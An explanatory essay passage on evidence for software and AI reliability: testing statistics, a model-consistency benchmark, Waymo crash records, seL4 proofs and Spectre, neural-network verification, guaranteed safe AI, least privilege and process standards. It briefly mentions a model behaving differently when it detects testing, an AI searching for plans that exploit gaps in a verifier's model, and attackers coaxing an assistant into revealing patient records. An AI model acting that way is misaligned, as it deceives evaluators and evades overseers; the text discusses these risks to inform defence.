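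The result depends on the prior, and one could reasonably object that very high failure rates are less plausible than low ones for carefully written professional software. A prior proportional to 1/√λ, which favours low rates, raises the chance from 50% to 71%. To reach 90%, the operator has to start with as much confidence as 8*t* earlier failure-free hours would have given. That confidence can be justified, but only by knowledge of the system's design and construction, because the test did not supply it.

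### The conditions behind the numbers

These calculations all assume that the test inputs are a representative sample of real ones, that the tests are independent, that the oracle catches every failure and that the system stays the same. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote partly for companies that count the hours their software has run without failure and want to "put in the numbers". They think this generally doesn't work, because these assumptions rarely hold.

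They insist that the inputs in future use must have exactly the same distribution as those in the record. For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops its normal job and shows a technician its internal data. If that combination never occurred in the old setting but sometimes occurs in the new one, the software will fail in the new setting, even though its record was perfect and almost all its inputs are the same. Conditions that nobody thinks of as inputs can matter too. In another of their examples, the developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

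An attacker can deliberately break the first condition. Suppose a strange sequence of words makes the assistant reveal a record, and ordinary patients would type it once in a trillion messages. A sample of ten million typical messages will almost certainly not include it, so the limit of 3 in ten million is correct for patients, but an attacker who discovers the sequence may make the assistant fail every time. The same condition is broken if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently than it does in use.

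If an oracle misses failures at random, the upper limit on the failure rate rises in inverse proportion to the share it detects. For example, if it detects half of all failures, n tests with no detected failures support a limit of 6/n instead of 3/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, such as plausible advice that is dangerous for patients with kidney disease, the tests set no limit on how often that kind occurs.

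If the vendor updates the model, the earlier test result applies only to the old version. The vendor may argue that the change was too small to matter, but tests of the old version can't establish that.

### Right once and right every time

Independence is easy to overlook because a computer can repeat a test any number of times. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently language models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Their benchmark, from Google, has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with different names, order or layout. The researchers put every question to each of 18 models six times. They then estimated the chance that a single answer is right, and the chance that all 16 answers are right when a model answers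 each question in a family four times. The last column below shows what the second figure would be if the 16 answers were independent.

| Model | One answer right | All 16 right | All 16 right, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
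| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The top five models are right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they get all 16 answers right in only 85.8% of families. Small differences between models also grow, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one answer and 29.4 points on all 16. A hospital that needs the right answer every time can therefore learn little from single-try accuracy alone.

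Even so, the models do better on all 16 than they would if their errors were independent, because the errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right on all four, so asking it the same question again reveals almost nothing new. If the hospital asked such a model 1,000 questions 10,000 times each, the ten million results would provide little more information than 1,000 tests.

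Rewording a question is more useful. Among the top 12 models, the correlation between errors on different questions in a family was only 0.09 to 0.20, where 0 means no connection and 1 means the errors always occur together. Even at 0.20, though, 100 rewordings of one question provide only about as much information about the average error rate as five unrelated questions.

Clustering also weakens the popular remedy of having a second system check the first. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 times and their failures are independent, they fail together once in ten billion. Butler and Finelli objected that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low rates. Kelly and colleagues found clear signs of dependence at much higher failure rates. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models, from three companies, failed the same version of the question, while the other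 three versions caused few errors.

These percentages are not failure rates for everyday use, because the researchers deliberately collected hard cases, keeping a question only if it had made at least one model fail while they were writing the benchmark. The percentages also depend on the mix of questions. The nine best models got everything right in 83% to 97% of text-only families, but in only 64% to 89% of families with pictures. An assistant that passes a test of typed questions may do noticeably worse when patients send photographs of their rashes.

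### The case for making sampling the core

Some specialists would say that these difficulties call for better sampling, and that nothing else can take its place. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, criticised a draft of the EU's AI Act for demanding large amounts of documentation without setting any level of quality that a test could check. In their view, the trustworthiness of an AI system lies "first and foremost" in three things:

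1. a definition of the domain of use that is precise enough for someone to draw random samples from it;
2. minimum performance requirements, which follow from an analysis of the risks;
3. a test of those requirements on independent random samples.

Nessler and colleagues make a strong argument for random sampling because it avoids a weakness of the alternatives. Engineers have no usable mathematical model of a large neural network, so they can't deduce how it will behave. Slight changes in the training set-up can lead to a very different result, and carefully balanced training data don't guarantee balanced behaviour. Random sampling works without any such deduction. Medicine relies on it for the same reason, since a trial can show that a drug works before anyone understands how. Nessler and colleagues are also stricter than most people who publish test scores. They reject fixed test sets,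 because information about a fixed set eventually gets into training, and want fresh samples that the developers have never seen.

The certification company TÜV AUSTRIA has built an auditing scheme on this idea. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) explains it with a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts. If 80% of the parts are blue and the rest red, a system can score 80% on a simple random sample while misjudging every red part. The definition of the domain must therefore specify how to draw the sample, for example with equal numbers of each colour.

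A score above the required accuracy may not be enough to show that a system meets the requirement. Suppose the requirement is more than 90% accuracy. A system that gets 94 of 100 samples right does not pass, because a system with exactly 90% accuracy would do at least that well about 12% of the time. A system that gets 188 of 200 right also scores 94%, but it passes because that probability falls to about 3%.

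This is a much better basis for a decision than a vendor's demonstration, and for the scratch detector it may be most of what a buyer needs. But the 3/n rule still applies. If the hospital accepts at most one dangerous reply in a million, it needs to test three million independent replies and find none dangerous. A nurse who spends a minute on each would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 working years. Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that high confidence can require a very large number of samples.

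Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling does not predict how a model withstands adversarial prompts, and that every update needs a new test. They use other methods to assess attacks and changes in the domain separately. For chatbots, they think a certificate could cover answers to typical first prompts.

Their claim that all other measures "come second" remains in dispute. That order makes sense if the main risk is a wrong answer to an ordinary question, but it is hard to defend for the rule that the assistant never shows a patient's record to a stranger, because attackers will try to break that rule.

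### What Waymo's miles support

Waymo's driverless taxis have produced one of the largest records of an AI system in real use. In September 2026 the company announced that they had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The comparison covers 271 million driverless miles, and Loupia advises some caution about the method (*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026).

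The two figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Chance can't explain a difference that large, so any serious doubt must be about whether the comparison with human drivers is fair. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Nessler and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence, and it supports a conclusion about average crash rates that no study of the software's design could have established.

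The average combines very different results from different cities. In the same study, the crash rate for Waymo vehicles was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

The record also did not establish how the cars behave in a rarer situation. In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" to public safety from repeated incursions into places where people were working, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo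 Freeway Operations* (2026) reported. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. The company pointed out that the incidents at the closure involved no collisions or injuries, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

Both the crash figures and the department's finding can be right, because a car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone creates a hazard but adds nothing to a count of injury crashes. Testing for this hazard should also be measured in closures encountered rather than miles driven. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. If its cars had passed 1,000 freeway closures correctly, the 3/n rule would still allow a rate as high as 3 incursions per 1,000 closures, however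 many millions of miles they had driven elsewhere.

Supporters of functional trustworthiness could fairly reply that Waymo should have treated freeway closures as a separate domain and sampled them separately. By November it had good reason to, because its cars had driven into construction zones in May and the company had taken corrective action. That action changed the system, so earlier miles were weak evidence of whether the new version would stay out of closures. Separate sampling could have tested the repair before the cars returned to the freeway. But before the first incident, no one would have known to sample closures separately unless they had already thought the cars might fail there.

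## What a mathematical proof establishes and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematical proofs, usually checked by a computer, to show that a system meets a requirement. Each proof is about a model, which is a mathematical description of the system, and shows that the model has one stated property as long as stated assumptions hold. Because the proof covers every possible run of the model, it can show that a particular failure never happens in any of them. By contrast, however many miles Waymo's cars drive, the record can only lower the upper bound on how often they fail.

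### A proof about opening records

Suppose a small program at the hospital controls who can open which record. In the model, P is the set of pairs (u, r) such that user u has permission to read record r, and O is the set of pairs such that u has r open. At the start, O is empty. The program can do four things:

- **Grant** adds a pair to P.
- **Open** adds a pair to O if the pair is in P, and otherwise does nothing.
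- **Close** removes a pair from O.
- **Revoke** removes a pair from P.

The requirement is that nobody ever has a record open without permission. Formally, O ⊆ P in every state, where O is the set of person-record pairs currently open and P is the set of pairs permitted. The proof is by induction. The requirement holds at the start because O is empty. If it holds before an action, it also holds afterwards, because granting permission only enlarges P, opening a record adds to O only a pair already in P, and closing a record only shrinks O.

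The requirement fails if a manager revokes a nurse's permission while the nurse has the record open, because the pair leaves P but stays in O. A tester who never tried the actions in that order would miss this, but nobody can complete the proof without dealing with it. Once the programmer makes "revoke" remove the pair from both sets, four short arguments prove the requirement for every sequence of actions, of any length, with any number of users and records.

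The theorem leaves a lot out. The program may contain a typing error that the model does not. The model also assumes that the program identifies each user correctly, so a visitor using the receptionist's password counts as the receptionist. The property concerns only open records, so a refusal that reveals that a neighbour is a patient does not violate it.

In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues list three ways in which published security proofs have failed: the proof was logically wrong, its assumptions were unrealistic, or the proven property was weaker than people thought. Their own proof is a good example of how much each of these matters.

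### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It shares out memory and processor time and keeps programs apart. The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code. In 2009 its developers completed a proof of functional correctness, meaning that the code does only what its specification allows. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, puts the proof's length at 200,000 lines. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code, but not the 1,200 lines that start the kernel or another 600 lines in assembly language. The whole project took about 25 person-years.

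The proof of confidentiality followed in 2013. It took another 27,756 lines of proof and about 51 person-months, and applied to a version with 8,830 lines of C. Murray and colleagues divided the computer into partitions, with a policy stating which partitions may send information to which. For example, partition 2 may read a page of partition 1's memory, but no information may flow back. They assumed that every program that runs after start-up is malicious, that the programs work together, and that the attacker knows all the code and how the system is set up. The proof shows that even then, the attacker cannot use memory, processor registers or anything else in the model to learn what the policy keeps secret.

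The researchers first proved the security property for the specification, which is much simpler than the code, and then showed that it also holds for the code. The second step needs care because a program can follow its specification and still leak a secret. For example, if the specification allows a system to output either 0 or 1, a program that always outputs a secret bit satisfies it. The researchers therefore had to remove from the specification every open choice whose outcome programs could observe, which took about 23 of the 51 person-months of work.

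The work also exposed leaks that surprised people who had known the kernel for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a program that gave up its own reference could find out whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues added the assumption that whoever sets up the system keeps a spare reference to every shared object where no partition can delete it. Other assumptions rule out most signals from devices and any device that writes to memory directly. The theorem doesn't apply to systems that don't meet these assumptions.

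A computer checked every step of the seL4 proof, so a logical error is the smallest concern. But a computer can't check whether people described the machine correctly. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that, for how the kernel reaches its own memory, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

### What Spectre changed

The model had no clock, so it could not represent leaks through timing, which Murray and colleagues wrote "certainly exist" in the kernel, for example through caches. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A program that shares a cache with another can time its own memory accesses and infer which locations the other has used.

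Spectre, an attack that became public in early 2018, exploits this. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts doing it. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker induces a wrong guess, so that the processor runs a piece of the victim's code that reads a secret and then uses a memory location that depends on the secret.
2. The processor notices the mistake and discards the result, but the cache still holds data from that location.
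3. The attacker times memory accesses to find out which location it was, and so learns the secret.

Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis* (2018) acknowledged that the kernel itself was vulnerable. Whether one program running on seL4 could attack another was "an unequivocal yes".

| Claim | After Spectre |
|---|---|
| The C code does only what the specification allows | Still holds |
| No program changes data without authorisation | Still holds, but a thief who has read a password can make changes in its owner's name |
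| Secrets do not leak through the channels in the model | Still holds |
| The model contains every channel through which information can leak | False, as the developers already knew |
| Secrets do not leak on a real computer | False on affected processors |

Böhme writes that Spectre violated the confidentiality guarantee, and treats it as a case in which nobody knew the system needed a certain property. That is a little unfair to Murray and colleagues, who had explicitly excluded timing, though they can't have foreseen how bad the leak would be. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*, Spectre showed that an attacker can turn even trustworthy code into a tool for leaking secrets. A buyer in 2013 could have learned that timing was a gap by reading the assumptions, but not from the words "proof of confidentiality" alone.

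The gap is still open. The developers try to close it by clearing or dividing the caches and making every switch between partitions take a fixed time, but they found that present hardware does not allow complete protection. They are also extending the proof to cover timing. Sison (2026) reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that the original plan had broken existing proofs in more than 685 places and that parts of the work remained to be done. Meanwhile, the company Proofcraft has proved confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors under the same assumptions, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

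The proofs are still useful despite these limits. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code over the same period, including the start-up code. These are the developers' own figures, but the comparison is informative because the same team wrote both kinds of code. The project also cites a study in which researchers used six processor-years trying to make CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof, produce wrong code. As of early 2011, it was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no such error.

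### Assumptions about what attackers can and cannot do

The seL4 proof relies on both kinds of assumption that Herley distinguishes. It assumes that attackers *cannot* learn anything through channels outside the model, which Spectre refuted. It also assumes that attackers *can* control every program on the machine. If no program on the hospital's computer is malicious, no observation will ever show that this second assumption was too pessimistic.

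Designers use the first kind to work out which defences are sufficient, and the second to work out which are necessary. For example, to meet the conditions of the seL4 theorem, programs must repeatedly check devices for new data instead of waiting for a signal, which is inefficient. If no program would have used those signals to leak information, the precaution is unnecessary.

### A hardness assumption that failed

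Cryptographers rely heavily on assumptions of the first kind. The Diffie–Hellman method, for instance, lets two people agree on a secret key over a public line, and Herley notes that its security proof assumes a certain calculation is too hard for the attacker. Theorists who study algorithms also use such hardness assumptions, and one they favoured turned out to be false in October 2026.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions on three variables at a time, such as "*a* is true or *b* is false or *c* is true". The task is to find out whether any assignment meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis is that no algorithm can do fundamentally better: for some constant c > 0, every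 algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

On 26 October, OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a minor factor,

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

Whatever the value of *c*, this exponent is smaller than *cn* once *n* is large enough, so the hypothesis is false, and so is its strong version, which concerned conditions on more variables. No experiment could have shown this, because the hypothesis is about how running time grows without limit, and any finite set of measured times is compatible with it.

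Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026), a page of blog posts by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and William Gasarch, lists results that depended on one of the two hypotheses:

- Finding the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another takes exponential time.
- Finding such a group of a given size *k* takes roughly as long as checking every group of *k* points.
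- Finding two perpendicular vectors in a large collection takes roughly as long as comparing every pair. (This one depended on the strong version.)

These statements may still be true, because a false hypothesis can have true consequences. But theorists had proved only that they follow from the hypothesis, so the reason for believing them is gone.

Anthropic found algorithms that are faster than two other assumptions allow. Theorists believed that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, but the new algorithm takes about n^1.9992. They also believed that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network takes about n³ steps, but the new algorithm takes about n^2.9995 when the distances are whole numbers. Theorists had shown that each problem is equivalent to 15 to 20 others, so the bound on finding three numbers was also wrong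 for all of its equivalents.

The algorithm does not make 3-SAT faster to solve in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. For the same reason, it does not help break the encryption that people use. Nine days after the announcement, Fortnow still made an exception for codebreaking when he wrote that practical tasks no longer seem to need a proof that P = NP, which would be a much stronger result than refuting ETH.

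The episode does show what hardness assumptions rest on. Two years earlier, Gasarch had written that people believed these three mainly because many had looked for faster algorithms without success. A clean report from a penetration test is similar evidence. A proof that relies on a hardness assumption replaces "nobody has broken this system" with "nobody has solved this problem". This is usually a great improvement, because far more people have worked on the problem than will ever examine the hospital's system. But people had searched for a faster 3-SAT algorithm for 27 years before one was found.

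### What engineers can prove about neural networks

Once training is over, a neural network is a long piece of arithmetic, so engineers can prove theorems about it. The usual one is local robustness, which means that small changes to one given input x₀ leave the network's answer unchanged:

for every x, if no component of x differs from x₀ by more than ε, then answer(x) = answer(x₀).

Suppose a tiny network marks a patient's message as urgent when a score *s* is positive. It has two inputs and two units:

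h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

s = 2h₁ − h₂

For x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the score is 0.9. If each input can change by up to 0.1, then x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.3, so h₁ is too, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most 0.3, so h₂ is too. The score is therefore at least 2 × 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the message stays urgent for all the infinitely many inputs in that range.

If each input can change by 0.2, the same method guarantees only that *s* is at least −0.3, which proves nothing, although *s* never actually falls below 0.1. The guaranteed minimum is too low because the method combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and no single input produces both. An exact method avoids this error by checking separately the cases where each unit is zero or positive, but the number of cases can double with every unit. With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

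Real methods are more sophisticated than this, but network size still limits them. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, found that existing methods could handle either a limited number of neurons or changes to a limited number of inputs. Traditional verification already struggled with more than several thousand lines of ordinary code, and they thought it unlikely to scale to networks with millions or billions of neurons. As of 2026, according to Sifakis, researchers had still achieved only restricted results of this kind.

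A proof of local robustness would be a limited guarantee, even for the model behind the hospital's assistant. It covers one input at a time and shows that the model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the model wrongly marks a message as not urgent, the proof shows that it makes the same mistake for every similar message. With text, stability may not be desirable, since "I have chest pain" and "I have no chest pain" differ by one word but should get different answers.

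The hospital would rather have a proof that the assistant's advice is harmless, but nobody has a formal definition of harmless advice. The rule O ⊆ P was easy to state because the program stores both sets. The assistant has no variable that records whether a reply will hurt the person who reads it, which may depend on their kidney function or on whether a relative drives them to hospital. The hospital could instead require that no reply recommend more than the maximum dose in a table. This rule is precise enough to prove something about, but a reply telling a patient with chest pain to wait until morning would satisfy it. Bensalem and colleagues observe that many of the properties people want from learned systems have no formal specification, and that some conflict with one another.

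### The debate on guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, nevertheless want developers of powerful AI to prove their systems safe, or at least calculate upper limits on the risk. Their programme, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks the system's actions against both.

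Supporters point out that nobody has to analyse the neural network itself. An untrusted AI can write an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and a small, trusted checker can reject the program if the proof fails. Another option is to run the AI inside software that has itself been proved to meet its specification. The seL4 kernel already does something similar when it runs an unverified copy of the Linux operating system inside one partition.

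The effort that proofs require is also a weaker objection than it was. In 2022 Fortnow thought it would be a long time before a machine could fill in the details of one of his research papers and verify the proof. By November 2026, he wrote on Computational Complexity, AI models were finding the proofs themselves.

Critics concentrate on the other two parts, the model and the specification, which has to define harm. The seL4 developers modelled a processor, which people designed, and still had to leave out the timing that Spectre exploited. A model of patients, hospitals or an economy would leave out far more. A capable AI searching for a plan the verifier will accept might find such gaps, as an attacker would.

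Supporters can reply that the model may be deliberately pessimistic, that an upper limit on risk can allow for uncertainty about the model, and that many useful tasks are narrow enough to specify. They can add that testing also depends on assumptions about the world, which testers seldom write down in full. These replies are convincing for something like the program that opens records, where a proof would be worth the effort. They are much less convincing for medical advice, where it is hard to state what the proof should show. Faster theorem-proving does little to solve that problem. It would have let Murray and colleagues finish their proof sooner, but the theorem would still have left out timing.

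## Arguing from design and from process

The seL4 developers spent about 25 person-years on a proof about a few thousand lines of code, and few buyers can pay for that. Nobody has proved that the hospital's assistant gives harmless advice. When engineers can neither prove a property nor establish it by testing, they can still give reasons to believe the system has it. Some reasons come from the design, which may make a whole class of failures impossible or harmless. Others come from the process, or how people specified, built, reviewed and changed the system.

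### Removing a class of failure

Suppose the first version of the assistant gives the language model a password to the whole record database and instructs it to open only the current patient's file. Tests can't show that the model will follow this instruction in every conversation. In the second version, the model has no password. When a patient logs in, a small program called a gateway fetches that patient's file and passes it to the model. A visitor may still talk the model into trying to reveal a neighbour's file, but the model doesn't have the file and can't get it.

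The redesign makes this requirement depend less on the model's behaviour, though the model behaves no better than before. The hospital therefore needs evidence about a few hundred lines of gateway code instead of a network with billions of parameters.

Engineers call this least privilege, which means that each component gets only the access it needs. It relies on isolation, which keeps components from interfering with one another, because a model that could write to the gateway's memory could change whose file the gateway fetches. The gateway also needs a fail-safe state, a harmless condition to fall back on when something goes wrong. If it can't establish who is logged in, it fetches nothing.

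Whether a state is harmless depends on the setting. Keeping the spoilers down is harmless for an Airbus in flight, but it was the wrong choice on the runway at Warsaw. Isolation is limited too, because it covers only the channels the designers thought of, as Spectre showed.

### Memory-safe code in Android

Both PHP flaws from October 2026 were memory errors. Programs written in C and C++ can read past the end of an array or use the address of memory they have already freed. Rust prevents both. Its compiler rejects code that might use a stale address, and the compiled program checks each array index and stops if it is out of range. Programmers can bypass some of these protections in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware.

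Google has been writing more and more of Android's new code in Rust. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), and their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years, according to the security company ThreatDown. Google's Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share had dropped below 20% for the first time.

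He also compared vulnerability rates. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million.

Chance can't explain this difference, even though a rate based on one event is very uncertain. If the true rate for Rust were above about one flaw per million lines, Google would have had less than a 5% chance of finding so few flaws, and even that rate is a thousand times lower than the rate for C and C++. A more serious doubt is that the figures count only the flaws people have found, and people have had much longer to search the old code. But if Google had found only one in 20 of the flaws in its Rust code, the rate would still be 250 times lower than for C and C++.

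The one vulnerability, which never reached a public release, was in CrabbyAVIF, a component that handles images. It came from unsafe code, which makes up about 4% of Android's Rust, and it allowed the program to write past the end of its memory. Android's standard memory manager puts unusable regions called guard pages next to large blocks of memory, so the error made the program crash instead of corrupting other data. Rust hadn't prevented the error, but the guard pages made it harmless, at least on phones that use this memory manager. Google was still working with other manufacturers to make it compulsory.

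Google was improving other defences during the same years, so this was not a controlled experiment. But we know how Rust prevents these errors, which makes it much easier to believe that Rust caused a large part of the fall. The argument doesn't extend to other kinds of error, which accounted for more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025. For example, a gateway written in Rust that doesn't check permissions will release any patient's file, even if it has no memory errors.

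### Judging software by how people built it

Software standards rely heavily on process because the alternatives are limited. *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards* (Graydon and Kelly, 2013) points out that nobody can directly measure how much a program contributes to safety or security. It contrasts this with the standard for XML, a document format, where anyone can check whether a document conforms by looking at it. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on safety engineering, gives part of the reason that standards rely on process. Statistical testing can't show that software meets the low failure rates people want, so most requirements on software concern how developers work. The chapter adds that people ultimately care about the product.

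For the assistant, process evidence would include who wrote the requirements, whether someone other than the programmer reviewed each change, and whether every requirement has a test. Other evidence is only useful if some process evidence supports it. If the vendor can't show that the version in use is the version that passed the tests, the hospital has no reason to think the results apply to it.

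Standards require more of this kind of evidence where more is at stake. In aviation, the standard is DO-178C. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that engineers have no agreed way to calculate failure rates for design errors, so the industry relies on activities meant to find and remove them. The first version of the standard, from 1982, prescribed one set of activities for everyone, and later versions made them depend on how critical the software is. The levels now run from E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety, to A, where failure could be catastrophic.

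At the top level, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Take the rule for the ground spoilers at Warsaw, which extend if both landing gear legs are compressed or if the wheels on both sides are turning fast enough. Four tests out of a possible eight are enough:

| Left leg compressed | Right leg compressed | Wheels on both sides fast enough | Correct result under the rule |
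|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Spoilers extend |
| No | Yes | No | Spoilers stay down |
| Yes | No | No | Spoilers stay down |
| No | Yes | Yes | Spoilers extend |

The first and second rows differ only in the left leg, the first and third only in the right leg, and the second and fourth only in the wheels. Testing these rows is an efficient way to find an "or" that should have been an "and". But it can't reveal a mistake in the rule itself, and the second row is the situation in which the rule kept the spoilers down at Warsaw.

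### What a safety or security rating means

IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels. *Concepts and Requirements*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains that for systems that work continuously, level 4 corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. These figures relate to random hardware failures, which engineers can estimate from records of how often components break. Software, however, doesn't wear out, and its failures come from mistakes that were there from the start.

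The level belongs to a safety function, such as opening a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats, and the software inherits it. The standard recommends development methods for the software but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that it reaches the corresponding failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood find the lack of this requirement odd, and they know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately demonstrated the rate to assessors. Demonstrating even the weaker end of level 4 with 95% confidence would take 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one copy. A supplier who advertises "level 4 software" is therefore usually describing the methods used to develop it.

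The security standard Common Criteria (2022) has seven evaluation assurance levels, and openly describes them as a balance between assurance and its cost.

| Level | What evaluators examine | What they do about attackers |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The product, its user guidance and a basic specification | Search public sources for vulnerabilities and try some attacks |
| EAL2 and EAL3 | Also design information and the developer's own tests | Check that it resists attackers with basic abilities |
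| EAL4 | Also the source code of the security functions | Assume somewhat more capable attackers |
| EAL5 | Also semi-formal design descriptions and a well-structured design | Assume attackers with moderate abilities |
| EAL6 and EAL7 | Also a formal model of selected security policies, and at EAL7 more extensive formal analysis | Assume attackers with high abilities |

Level 4 is probably the highest level to which an existing product can be upgraded economically. Level 7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function.

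A higher level doesn't mean a more secure product, as TechTarget's *Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL)* (2014) notes, because evaluators judge each product against its own list of security requirements. One hospital record system might reach level 5 with a list that covers only the login screen, while another reaches level 2 with a list that also covers who can read which file and what happens to deleted records. The level 5 rating gives more confidence, but in a narrower claim that matters less to the hospital.

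### How well process predicts quality

Graydon and Kelly examined whether meeting the Common Criteria is good reason to think a product is secure. They wrote out the standard's requirements as an argument for that conclusion, then looked for vague terms, hidden assumptions and missing evidence. They found 121 issues, although experts had already reviewed and revised the text several times. These were weaknesses in the reasoning, and they didn't measure whether certified products have fewer vulnerabilities than others.

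Nobody seems to have good measurements of this kind for safety either. Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that aviation software has a good safety record but that little is known about whether the standards work. The record might be due to the standards, but also to cautious manufacturers, backup systems or pilots who cope when software fails.

The effect of a standard is hard to measure by direct comparison because good critical software fails so rarely. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that we can't expect to judge standards by counting faults or failures when there should be hardly any to count. When someone suggested that standards include only procedures with empirical support, Ladkin (2015), in *Standards and Reform*, replied that standards would then have to drop risk analysis, because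 he couldn't think of one system that people had developed both with and without it and then compared.

More frequent outcomes are easier to study. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size, made by overlapping groups of Android developers. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Among medium and large changes, developers had to withdraw the Rust ones about a quarter as often. Nobody assigned the languages at random, but the comparison is still evidence that a decision about how to build software affects its quality, though it doesn't establish how often the software will cause a catastrophe.

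Rushby and colleagues have a theory of how process evidence could help with rare failures. Suppose that good development gives a probability *p₀* that the software has no faults at all, and that if it does have faults, it fails on each demand with probability *q*. The chance that it handles *n* demands without failing is then

p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − q)ⁿ.

If *q*, the chance that faulty software fails on a given demand, is 1 in 1,000, software that certainly has faults has almost no chance of surviving 10,000 demands. If there is a 90% chance that the software has no faults, its chance of survival is at least 90%, however many demands it faces. An operator needs this kind of prior confidence to predict a more than even chance that the software will run without failure for as long again as it already has.

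The 90% is hard to justify. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim that at most 1% of programs from some process contain faults would take 300 such programs, all faultless, and it could take decades of use to find out whether they were. "Faultless" also means only that a program meets its requirements, which may be wrong.

### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Some questions about a system can be answered from its history but not by inspecting it. Many websites and programs sign messages with elliptic-curve cryptography, which depends on a choice of curve. The US standards agency NIST published a set of recommended curves in 2000. Each came with a seed, a string of 20 bytes that a mathematical function scrambles to produce one of the numbers defining the curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them.

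Nobody can run the scrambling function backwards, so the NSA could not have picked a weak curve and worked out its seed. But it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only the agency knew about. People had reason to worry, because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*).

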